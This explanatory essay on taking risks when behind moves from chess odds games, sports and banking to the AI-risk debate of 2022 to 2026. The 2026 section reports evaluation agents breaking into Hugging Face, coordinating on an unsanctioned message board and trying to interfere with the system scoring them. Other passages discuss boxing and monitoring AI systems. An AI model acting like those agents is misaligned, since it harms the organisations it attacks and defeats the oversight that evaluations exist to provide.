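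Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at about three minutes per player. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and titled players played more than 400 games at the slower speed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best result was Felix Xie's 25 to 32. The players who beat Leela needed more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move helped them a great deal. Kaufman was sure that Leela would do noticeably worse with every added minute.

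### When the opponent doesn't make the mistake

Leela's results depend on a correct assumption about its opponent. When Joshi had the program play itself from the normal starting position, with a very low limit on how far it explored the opponent's replies, both sides chose moves that work against weak players but may be objectively bad. Games with ordinary search were mostly draws, but at the lowest limit about 70% ended in a win for one side, because each side relied on errors that a better player would not make. Assuming a weak opponent took Leela from 25% to 82% when it played without its queen, but weakened its play in a fair game against an equal.

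Leela also loses points when its settings assume too strong an opponent. They are based on a player good enough to score 50% at the given handicap, so Leela often allows an early draw if the opening has gone badly. In Jerusalem, weaker players took those draws, though Leela might have outplayed them later. Partly for this reason, its performance rating was about 100 points higher against titled players than against the whole field.

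An expected mistake can therefore be a real out, with a probability that someone can estimate from past games. Leela's developers had a great deal of evidence for their estimate because people had played over a million games against its odds versions by December 2025, whereas Raemon's participants had almost none for theirs. Assuming that the opponent will make a particular mistake instead of playing perfectly is a comfortable improbability unless the player has a reason to believe it beyond needing it to be true.

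Leela has the worse position, but it is also a far better player than the people it beats, and complicated positions reward skill. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares these games to proposals to keep powerful AI systems under tight restrictions while people use them for research, with the AI as the handicapped player. The post adds that the games do little to settle the dispute over such proposals, because its author's doubts about them don't depend on how capable a superintelligence would be.

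In Yudkowsky's bleak picture, humanity is more like a beginner who starts a queen down against Leela. A beginner gains little by keeping such a game complicated, because most of the extra mistakes will be their own. They would do better to look for an out that doesn't require the stronger player to blunder, or for a way to avoid starting the game.

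## Field data: competitors, firms and governments that are behind

Professional coaches in hockey and American football have taken fewer risks when behind than theory recommends, even though they know far more about their outs than Raemon's puzzle players did. They know the score and how much time is left, and they or their rivals have faced nearly the same choice thousands of times. Owners of failing banks and leaders of losing wars may take too many risks, and much of the difference comes from who bears the losses when a gamble fails.

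### A goal down in hockey

A losing ice hockey team may pull the goalie, which means replacing its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes a goal more likely at both ends. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) measured the effect with data from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season.

| Chance of scoring in ten seconds | Goalie in | Goalie pulled |
|---|---|---|
| Losing team | 0.65% | 1.97% |
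| Leading team | 0.65% | 4.30% |

A losing hockey team that pulls its goalie becomes three times as likely to score but more than six times as likely to concede, which worsens its goal difference by about 0.14 goals a minute on average. But losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. With a minute left, a team that is one goal down has about a 3.8% chance of scoring the next goal if it keeps its goalie, and about 10.1% if it pulls the goalie. The leaders' chance of scoring next rises from 3.8% to 22%, but this hardly matters with so little time left.

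Earlier in the game, conceding another goal does matter, because the team could still have recovered from one goal down with its goalie in place. Asness and Brown weigh the better chance of scoring against the greater risk of conceding. They work backwards from the end of the game, as Ekhad and Zeilberger did for a gambler with a deadline, and use ten-second steps. They find that a team should pull its goalie with 6:10 left if it is one goal down and 13:00 left if it is two down. If a team pulls its goalie when two down and then scores, it should put the goalie back until 6:10 is left.

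NHL coaches whose teams were behind commonly waited until about the last minute to pull the goalie. Asness and Brown estimate that pulling the goalie at the best time, rather than never, earns a team about four more points in the standings over an 82-game season. A win is worth two points, and four more points would have put two extra teams into that season's playoffs.

Beaudoin and Swartz (2010), in *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed method. They built a simulator from every goal and penalty of the 2007–08 NHL season and ran each strategy 150 million times. Coaches that season typically pulled the goalie with 1:00 left when one goal down and 1:30 left when two down. For a visiting team one goal down with three minutes left, pulling the goalie immediately averaged 0.253 points, compared with 0.205 under the usual practice. For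 a home team two down with six minutes left, the best rule they tried averaged 0.080 points, compared with 0.051.

Beaudoin and Swartz's most aggressive rules gained about 1.5 points over a whole season. This is less than Asness and Brown's four points, partly because Beaudoin and Swartz compared their rules with what coaches already did.

Neither pair tested their advice in real games. Their scoring rates come from minutes when coaches chose to pull the goalie, mostly near the end. Six attackers might do worse over six minutes, as they tire and opponents learn to defend against them. Asness and Brown found that if the losing team scored 25% less often with its goalie out, it should still pull the goalie with about four minutes left. The rate would have to fall by 60% for one minute to be the right time. We can therefore be much more confident that coaches waited too long than that 6:10 is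 the right moment.

Beaudoin and Swartz also describe a game in April 2009 in which Patrick Roy, a famous former goalkeeper coaching a Canadian junior team, pulled his goalie with over twelve minutes left. His team was three goals down, and penalties had just left the opponents two skaters short. The opponents scored into the empty net and won 4–1, and angry fans called the strategy stupid on radio shows.

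With NHL scoring rates, Roy's approach earned 0.081 points in the simulator, compared with 0.066 for the usual practice. A bolder plan earned 0.075 by keeping the goalie off the ice until the score was level, unless the team was shorthanded. Junior teams score more often, which favours waiting longer, so Beaudoin and Swartz couldn't say whether Roy was right in his own league.

### Fourth down in American football

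An American football team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can "go for it" and try to gain the remaining distance, but if it fails, the opponents take over the ball at that spot. It can instead kick for three points if it is close enough, or kick the ball far down the field so that the opponents start in a worse position.

Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, studied the choice between kicking and going for it on fourth down, using records of 732 National Football League (NFL) games from 1998 to 2000. He first estimated how many points possession is worth at each place on the field, using only the first quarter, when the score has little effect on tactics. Teams rarely went for it, so he used 4,733 third-down plays to estimate what would have happened if they had. Going for it was better on average on 1,068 first-quarter fourth downs, and teams kicked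 on 959 of them.

A team two yards from the goal line can kick for an almost certain three points or try for a touchdown, which is worth about seven and succeeds about three times in seven. Both choices average three points, but trying for the touchdown is better because a failed try leaves the opponents with the ball near their own goal line. Romer estimates that trying raises the chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, yet teams in this position kicked all nine times.

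Romer then examined 3,065 fourth downs, all after the first quarter, on which a team trailed by at least four points but could still reasonably hope to win. By his first-quarter standard, these teams should have gone for it 1,147 times, but did so 596 times.

That is about half as often as he recommends, compared with about a ninth as often in the first quarter. So teams take more risks when they trail, but not enough. The real shortfall was probably larger, because his standard only maximises average points and a trailing team should accept more risk than that.

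Romer roughly estimates that better fourth-down choices throughout a game would raise a team's chance of winning by 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

Aaron Schatz, who edited the website Football Outsiders, told Scientific American that defences would play very differently against a team that often went for it on fourth down, which would change its success rate. Romer had compared 1,338 real fourth-down attempts with his third-down estimates and found almost no difference, but this can't settle Schatz's objection, because teams rarely went for it at the time. The objection matters most for close decisions. It matters less two yards from the goal line, where a try succeeds about 45% of the time and defences would have to cut that to below 18% to make kicking the better choice.

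### Why coaches hold back

Ordinary dislike of risk can't explain these choices, because a game has only two results. Romer suggests that coaches, owners or fans may dislike seeing a failed gamble lower the chance of winning during a game, or that coaches may be trying to win but relying on overly cautious intuitions.

If a team needs one yard and is between its opponents' 35- and 40-yard lines, Romer estimates that kicking gives it about a 51% chance of winning. Going for it succeeds 64% of the time and gives an overall chance of winning of about 53.3%. To be indifferent between the two, a coach would have to care roughly three times as much about a fall in the chance of winning as about an equal rise.

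Blame could produce the same choice with a much smaller distortion. Suppose a failed attempt damages the coach's reputation whether or not the team goes on to win. Going for it adds 2.3 percentage points to the chance of winning but fails 36% of the time, so the coach will kick if the blame for one failure hurts as much as losing about 6% of a win (2.3/36).

Such blame seems likely. Marginal Revolution's *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004) points out that nobody sees the first down a team would have made if it hadn't punted. The Baseline Scenario (2009) criticizes commentators for calling a good decision bad when the attempt fails. Asness and Brown argue that a hockey coach who pulls the goalie with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 faces harsh criticism, while one who waits and loses 2–1 can say his players were unlucky. They also suggest that pulling the goalie early might spoil the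 last few minutes for spectators, in which case some of the caution could be good business.

Romer proposed a way to tell his explanations apart. If coaches were making mistakes, better data and analysis should gradually change their decisions, but if coaches or their employers disliked the risk, the decisions should stay the same. Scientific American reported that fourth-down attempts held fairly steady from 2002 to 2006, and *What was lost?*, a later statistical study, reported no known evidence that Romer's work had changed coaches' decisions.

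NFL teams have since become much more willing to go for it on fourth down, especially from the late 2010s, and Asness and Brown wrote in 2018 that hockey coaches had recently begun to pull their goalies earlier. These changes fit the idea that coaches learned from their mistakes. They also fit the idea that coaches try to avoid blame, because people can criticise a coach for kicking once the statistical advice is well known.

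### Trading points for variance

Pulling the goalie lowers a team's average score and makes the result more variable. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, gives a general rule for deciding when such a trade is worthwhile. If many plays remain and they are independent of one another, the final margin roughly follows a normal distribution. The team should choose the strategy with the highest value of

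Z = (own average − opponent's average) / √(own variance + opponent's variance),

where each average includes the points already scored. An underdog's Z is negative, so a larger variance helps, as it did for the bird that needed 24 seeds.

In one of Skinner's basketball examples, a team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots, while its opponent takes only two-point shots and makes 55% of them. Switching to threes lowers the team's average from 1.0 to 0.9 points per shot, but raises the variance from 1.0 to 1.89. If each side has 20 possessions left, the rule gives these chances of winning.

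| Points behind | Only twos | Only threes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 15% |
| 8 | about 6% | about 6% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The team should switch to three-pointers when it is about eight points behind. At sixteen behind, threes double its chance of winning but raise its average losing margin from 18 points to 20. Skinner notes that a coach might still refuse because a very heavy defeat could get them fired.

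He also shows that an underdog can gain by slowing the game down, even when slightly behind, if plenty of time remains. Fewer possessions give the stronger team fewer chances to use its advantage, much as bold play reduces the number of unfavourable bets a gambler makes.

Skinner's percentages are illustrations, and he doesn't measure what real teams do. In his example, a team's success rate stays the same however often it shoots threes. In practice, defenders adjust to a shot they see often, so the best strategy is usually a mix of shots, with more threes when the team is far behind and time is short.

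### Weightlifters who are just behind the leaders

Researchers can't easily tell from a score how much risk a competitor meant to take. In weightlifting they can see the intention separately from the result, because athletes announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two types of lift, and the heaviest successful lift of each type counts. A heavier weight is riskier to attempt because the lift is more likely to fail, but it counts for more if it succeeds.

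Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used records of 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Because strong lifters both rank higher and lift more, comparing different lifters would be misleading. Genakos and Pagliero instead compared each lifter's own attempts at different ranks within the same competition, controlling for the weight of the previous attempt and whether it succeeded.

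Weightlifters announced heavier weights as their rank fell from first to sixth, then lighter ones as it fell further. In sixth place, they attempted at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, which is half the usual increase between attempts. Below seventeenth place, they took no more risk than in first. The announced weight also rose noticeably between third place and fourth, the first rank without a medal.

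This partly fits the theory, since athletes gamble most when a medal is still within reach. The caution of lower-ranked athletes isn't necessarily a mistake. A lifter in twentieth place may have no plausible chance of lifting enough to win a medal but still care about finishing fifteenth, in which case the payoff is no longer win-or-lose.

Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes were at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. They think pressure probably hurt the leaders' performance. Being behind may therefore improve performance as well as increase the appetite for risk, at least among professionals with several attempts left. These estimates don't show whether attempting a kilogram more or less would have won the lifters more medals.

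*Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examined professional teams in a two-stage contest and found no support for the expectation that teams that were behind would take more risk because they had nothing to lose.

### Fund managers behind at mid-year

Mutual fund managers usually earn more when their funds grow. According to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), new money tends to go to the funds that did best over the calendar year, and the reward rises steeply near the top. A manager who is behind in June may therefore gain a lot by catching up and lose little by falling further behind.

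*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) compared how much the returns of 334 growth-oriented funds varied before and after the middle of each year from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year tended to increase their volatility more than funds that were ahead.

Jeffrey Busse repeated the test with daily returns in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001), and the effect disappeared. He traced the earlier result to a bias in volatility estimates based on monthly returns, which arises because one day's return is correlated with the next. Monthly returns also give less precise estimates. If a fund's true monthly volatility is 5%, an estimate from six independent months could easily fall anywhere between 2% and 8%, while an estimate from about 125 trading days would usually fall between 4.4% and 5.6%. Unlike the bias, these random errors would largely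 cancel over hundreds of funds.

Models of competition among fund managers also disagree about whether those who are behind take more risk. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* presents a model in which managers can't bet on falling prices, and those who are ahead choose the more volatile portfolios. Some studies that seem to contradict the idea of a tournament may therefore support this version of it. Because the models make opposite predictions and one prominent finding disappeared with better data, research on fund managers is weak evidence that people gamble when they are behind.

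### Gambling for resurrection

When a fund manager's gamble fails, most of the loss falls on the investors. The problem is worse at a bank that is already insolvent. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100, its assets are worth 90, and the government insures the deposits. The owners can hold safe assets or buy an asset that will be worth 130 with 20% probability and 50 otherwise.

| | Assets | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
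|---|---|---|---|
| Safe assets | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Gamble succeeds (20%) | 130 | 30 | 0 |
| Gamble fails (80%) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Gamble, on average | 66 | 6 | 40 |

Economists call this choice gambling for resurrection. The owners are ruined if they do nothing, so any chance of recovery is worth taking for them. The gamble gives them 6 on average but costs the insurer another 30, a net loss of 24.

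The owners are playing to an out, and they reason as Craig Jones did when he aimed Char at Ruel. But if Jones's gamble had failed, he would have lost only a game he was already losing, and nobody else would have been harmed. If the bank's owners had to cover every loss themselves, the safe choice would cost them 10 and the gamble would cost them 34 on average, so they would refuse the gamble.

Many American savings and loan associations were tempted to gamble in the 1980s, after rising interest rates made them insolvent. Regulators let hundreds stay open with insured deposits, and some grew quickly by making risky property loans. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) estimated that the crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Gambling explains only part of that figure, because interest rates had already caused large losses, property prices later fell, and some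 managers committed fraud.

George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). They model a leader who knows more than the public about how a war is going and expects to lose office if it ends in defeat. Suppose the leader would certainly be removed for making peace now, while another year of fighting has a 10% chance of victory. A leader who cares only about staying in power should fight on, however many people die. By the cost test, the country should fight on only if a 10% chance of victory is worth a year of deaths.

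The public can't easily remove this incentive, because the threat of dismissal that gives a losing leader a reason to continue a war also discourages leaders from starting reckless ones. Downs and Rocke offer a theory of the incentive, but it is hard to measure how often leaders act on it. A leader who prolongs a losing war may be protecting their position, but may also be too optimistic or believe the cause is worth the deaths.

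### Who pays, and when the game ends

Coaches take too few risks on behalf of the people they work for, and insolvent bankers take too many. A coach whose gamble fails gets much of the blame, even though losing by more does the team almost no harm. If an insolvent banker's gamble fails, the insurer loses a great deal and the banker loses nothing more. So people tend to be too cautious when they will be blamed for a visible risk, and too bold when others will bear the loss. The evidence for excessive caution is stronger, because researchers can compare thousands of similar decisions in sport with a calculated best choice, which they can't do for wars.

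Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe might mistakenly avoid a good but unusual plan because its failure would embarrass them, or adopt a dangerous one because they expect to lose anyway and don't count the harm to everyone else. Having nothing to lose is a sound reason to gamble only if everyone the gamble could hurt also has nothing to lose.

They also lack the information that makes the calculations in sport possible. A coach knows the rules, can estimate the odds from past games, and knows when play will stop. Asness and Brown point out that even investors lack most of this, since markets change and a loss this year carries over into the next. A catastrophe may have no precedent, and people may disagree about whether they are losing.

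Not knowing the deadline can greatly change the advice. Suppose a coach who is one goal down wants only the best chance of scoring the next goal. With Asness and Brown's scoring rates and a visible clock, the coach should pull the goalie with a little under five minutes left. Now suppose there is no clock, and the game has the same chance of ending in each ten-second interval it reaches. The coach should then pull the goalie whenever the average time remaining is below about 14.5 minutes, because even at that average the game has a 29% chance of ending within five minutes.

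In this example, an unknown deadline therefore favours gambling earlier, but only if the coach is right about the odds. If the team's scoring rate with the extra attacker is a quarter lower than the coach believes, the threshold falls from 14.5 minutes to about 7.5. A hockey coach can check that rate against more than 2,000 minutes of play from a single season.

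## The AI-risk debate as a case record, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can compare thousands of fourth downs, but the development of advanced AI happens only once. Still, the people who argued about it in 2022 wrote down which events might save humanity, and Yudkowsky forecast how developers would behave. By December 2026, some of the events they had listed had partly happened.

### The outs people named

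Ladish had suggested looking for alignment methods, exceptional researchers and policies that would buy time. In the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, readers added more specific outs. One hoped that an AI system would do very public damage shortly before anyone built a fully general one, leaving a small chance to rein in research. The same reader also proposed a new Luddite movement that would slow research by ten years through agitation and political dealing, and enforced guidelines that would stop developers from building anything not provably safe. Those guidelines would first require a way to prove that a system is safe.

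Another reader proposed paying Fields medallists, Nobel laureates and similar people as much as top athletes to work on alignment for about a year, regardless of results. People called the idea "pay Terry Tao $10M", after the mathematician. A third reader wanted to put AI aside and learn to back up human minds. Someone replied that a backup wouldn't help if somebody else then built a powerful AI that took it apart for spare parts.

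People can work directly on most of these outs, but they can only prepare for the damaging incident. Preparation could still matter a good deal, because suddenly alarmed politicians may turn to whatever proposal somebody has already drafted.

In his April 2022 post, Yudkowsky made forecasts that count against several of these hopes. He expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He expected managers who saw a warning sign in a model to carry on, because the sign would be ambiguous and their competitors would be close behind. He also doubted that a shock would help, because he thought people don't suddenly make much more careful decisions when they are scared.

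### MIRI looks for a different out

MIRI had already changed its plans several times. Its founders started it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and it turned to alignment around 2003. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that a research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for a better approach.

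In 2023 MIRI turned to politics. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said at the start of 2024 that its first aim was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its public communications would support that aim, and research would probably get a lower priority than either. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

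MIRI's hopes for the two routes had moved in opposite directions. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of the staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. But the public had taken warnings more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's call in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the Senate majority leader opened a forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

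Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. Suppose technical research had once offered a 2% chance of success and policy 0.5%, and new evidence changed these to 0.5% and 1%. The best available chance would have halved, but MIRI should still switch to policy. A planner can therefore change outs for good reasons while becoming more pessimistic overall.

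He also thought that policy groundwork might become useful if a major but survivable AI disaster alarmed politicians. Ladish's reader had described such an incident two years earlier.

One MIRI researcher dissented. This researcher thought MIRI was better at research than at advocacy, and expected persuading scientists and AI company leaders to achieve more over the next one to three years than regulation would. An outside commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical work. Both objections are about whether MIRI was the right organisation to pursue this out, not whether the out was the best one available.

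In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. In a discussion of MIRI's funding, an employee called the book a clear success, and defended the research push of 2020 and 2021 as the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing. That defence is legitimate, because the result of a bet doesn't prove whether it was right to make it, just as drawing Lightning Helix didn't prove Craig Jones right. But when another participant asked how MIRI knew which projects had succeeded and whether their goals had been worthwhile, the employee's answer included no measure of the projects' effect on the danger. Without such a measure, an organisation that makes long-shot bets can't easily tell good ones from bad ones.

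### Whether ordinary measures could be enough

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought in 2023 that humanity might not need an out, a possibility he called "success without dignity". He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on misaligned AI stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries.

His argument has two stages. In the first, developers build AI systems of roughly human ability and find them fairly easy to align. The systems learn human concepts from huge amounts of text, so a little further training may make them do what their supervisors intend. Developers could also use methods already proposed, such as training some AIs to look for evidence that others are dangerous.

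In the second stage, aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help people deal with the remaining danger. They might find an alignment method that works for much more capable systems, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough that governments enforce strict standards. They might also patch security holes so quickly that people could contain even very capable AIs.

Karnofsky considered three main objections. AI might pass human ability too quickly for anyone to make use of the first stage, ambitious goals might come with human-level ability, and a few misaligned systems might win even against many aligned ones. He thought each was less than 50% likely. This is limited reassurance, because if each objection had a 45% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only about 17%. That chance would be higher if the objections tended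 to be right or wrong together.

Karnofsky also disagreed with pessimists about what to do. Many of them believed only a miracle could help, so nothing mattered except gaining time for one and supporting brilliant people with unexpected ideas. He thought monitoring, computer security, and a good reputation with regulators could all improve the odds. He suspected the pessimists' view appealed to people who preferred research to public relations. If he was right, that preference might also explain why people playing to their outs list so much research.

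This is the most complete case for generic play in the AI debate, because it describes a way for many small improvements to add up to survival. Its weakest part is the comparison with past successes. Karnofsky pointed out that the eradication of smallpox, like most successful projects, would have looked messy up close. Health workers who failed in one village could try again, but Yudkowsky thought AI developers would face dangers they couldn't fully test for beforehand.

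Karnofsky's hopes for the first stage also depended on how developers trained their systems. In 2023 developers trained them mostly on text, with a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that gets good results. He thought this mix was relatively safe but guessed that it would change for the worse. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so one of the conditions that made the path look easy has weakened.

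### Planning by theories of victory

A planner who wants something more systematic than a list of outs can write a theory of victory. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, uses the term for a description of how humanity avoids an existential catastrophe and of the steps that lead to that outcome, of which an out may be only one.

Convergence Analysis suggests that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide people's actions, and keep working over time. Many proposals would fail the last test. A 1% risk of catastrophe every year adds up to about 63% over a century. If the risk started at 1% but fell by a twentieth of its value each year, the total would never exceed about 18%, however long humanity lasted. A treaty that only held the risk steady might still be worth having if it gave people time to develop something better.

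The organisation recommends testing plans against several possible futures, because nobody has a good record of forecasting AI. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In one 2019 tournament, forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance on AI questions.

Three possible arrival dates for general AI and three levels of technical difficulty give a planner nine futures to consider, and each added uncertainty multiplies that number. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertain features of AI's development that could combine in more than 15 million ways. They used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, which brings back some of the unreliability that scenarios are meant to avoid.

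Even a rough grid can separate plans that might help in most of the nine futures, such as strong international regulation, from plans that work in only a few, such as those that rely on technical safety being easy. A planner who fills in the grid can see how much betting on one out gives up in the other futures.

Some people argue for ignoring any future in which AI safety is hopeless. Ignoring those futures is safe when choosing between two plans for surviving AI, but not when choosing between AI work and something else. In an online discussion, one participant said that if AI safety is likely to fail, people should fund global health instead. Another replied that in that case the people they saved would die soon anyway.

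Suppose a donor is 90% sure that AI will kill everyone in ten years, and can save a child who would live another 60 years if it doesn't. Saving the child adds 15 years of life on average, and nine of those come from the futures in which AI kills everyone. The second participant is right that the danger makes saving the child less valuable, since it cuts the expected gain from 60 years to 15. But a donor who ignored the futures in which everyone dies would leave out nine of those 15 years.

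### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents also tried to interfere with the system scoring them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

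Two months later the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending more on safety was no longer enough. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his reasons as the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build its successors. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

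Amodei wanted each company to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Next, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, he wanted the governments of those countries to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He didn't ask anyone to stop training models. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown wouldn't let it overtake the United States.

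OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Governments were less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto concludes that the slowdown probably won't happen.

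Some restraint followed the incidents. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported another pause in September, after agents probed American government websites. At the end of that month, six companies signed a voluntary, nonbinding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

In November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern it. Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that competitors feel pressure to copy. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to set that example, which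 pushes its rivals to race as well. He thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low to make this worthwhile.

### How the 2022 expectations have held up

| Expected or hoped for in 2022 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A damaging incident would prompt restraint | An incident led to pauses and promises, but no binding slowdown |
| A shock wouldn't make people much more careful | Companies became somewhat more careful; governments resisted slowing down |
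| If some developers held back, another would cause the catastrophe | Untested, because no leading developer stopped for long |
| A public movement would slow research | Concern spread widely, without a ten-year delay |
| Researchers would find a technical solution | Developers still wanted more time to work on alignment |

The Hugging Face attack is the closest match to an out that somebody named in advance. It was public, did real damage, and came early enough for people to respond. It counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's view of shocks, and OpenAI's pauses count against his forecast that managers would see a warning and carry on. But he had described an ambiguous sign inside a model, which managers could ignore much more easily than a break-in at another company, so he could still be right about subtler warnings.

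In his forecast about Facebook, Yudkowsky dismissed restraint by two companies because it might delay the catastrophe by only about a year. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a lot from current models. These periods are similar, so the two disagree mostly about what researchers could do with the time. In 2022 Yudkowsky saw no plan that might work, so an extra year would have seemed nearly useless to him.

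None of this makes survival likely. Suppose an observer gives humanity a 5% chance of surviving, and thinks an attack like the one in July was twice as likely if AI is too hard to control as if it isn't. The attack then halves the odds of survival. If the companies' response was twice as likely in a world where people coordinate and survive as in one where they don't, it doubles the odds, and the estimate returns to 5%. If the attack was instead four times as likely when AI is too hard to control, the observer would end at about 2.6%, even after counting the companies' response.

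This estimate depends a great deal on whether the attacks came from uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence, though Alberto thinks the distinction doesn't matter for his argument. Companies can correct negligence with better procedures, so it should lower the odds by less than uncontrollable technology would.

A slowdown is also only one of the things that would have to go right. If there is a 30% chance of a real slowdown, and it would raise the chance of survival from 5% to 15%, the overall chance of survival is 8%. Even if governments agreed to a slowdown tomorrow, there would still be an 85% chance that humanity doesn't survive, on these figures.

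### A hundred people playing at once

Nobody controls all the people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe the way a Magic player controls the cards in their hand. Raemon, a reader who later ran the puzzle exercise, feared that a hundred people playing to their outs would often work against each other.

Good intentions don't prevent this. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described one form of the problem, the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several groups can carry out a plan alone, the group that most overestimates the plan's value decides whether it happens.

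Suppose ten groups are each considering whether to publish details of a dangerous AI capability to prove that it exists. Each group judges independently, with a 10% chance of approving publication if it is harmful and a 70% chance if it is good. They could agree to publish only if some minimum number approve.

| Groups that must approve | A harmful plan goes ahead | A good plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
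| 1 | 65% | almost always |
| 3 | 7% | 99.8% |
| 6 | about 0.01% | 85% |

Even if every group is right about harmful plans nine times in ten, a harmful plan usually goes ahead when any group can act alone. Requiring three groups to approve removes most of the danger and blocks almost no good plans. The gain is smaller if the groups share the same mistakes, as they may if they all read the same few writers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise groups in this position to give weight to others' decisions not to act when they could have.

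A pause has the reverse problem, because a single developer can spoil it. If a pause needs ten developers to hold back and each has a 90% chance of doing so, it works only about 35% of the time. If it needs only two, it works 81% of the time. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, an agreement between the two companies might achieve much more than Yudkowsky expected in 2022, but only while their lead lasts.

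People can also waste effort by all choosing the same out. Take the earlier outs A and B, where A comes up 10% of the time, B comes up 5% of the time, and they never come up together. Suppose if an out comes up, the n people who prepared for it succeed with probability n/(n + 20), so each extra person adds less than the one before. If all hundred people reason separately and choose A, the likelier out, they succeed 8.3% of the time. If sixty prepare for A and forty for B, they succeed 10.8% of the time.

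This case for a portfolio assumes that the groups don't damage each other's work, which was Raemon's concern. In the example, splitting up stops being worthwhile if the people preparing for B reduce the chance of using A by more than a third. A public campaign against AI companies might do that to people trying to influence the same companies from inside, while a team studying alignment and a team drafting laws are much less likely to interfere with each other.

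A portfolio can also include work that would help only if another out came up. After MIRI changed its strategy, one commenter suggested training researchers in mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) so they would be ready to use a temporary pause in AI development. Others thought uploading was decades away, while dangerous AI might be only a few years off. The suggestion makes sense only if a pause is likely to be long enough for trained researchers to develop uploading but too short to build the field from nothing.

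### Living by the rule for years

A game of Magic rarely lasts an hour, but people who play to their outs in AI may do so for much of their working lives. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) is one LessWrong writer's account of doing this for several years. The writer compares the experience to having a loved one with a terminal illness and a small, uncertain number of years left, except that everyone has the illness. The writer had become a parent the year before and couldn't promise their daughter that she would have an adolescence.

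The guide's main advice is to accept painful feelings without accepting the outcome that causes them. The writer won't take comfort in believing weak plans will work, but keeps working in case something unexpected helps. They call this "creating space for miracles." They put the chance of such luck at perhaps 3% or 5%, but say they don't know.

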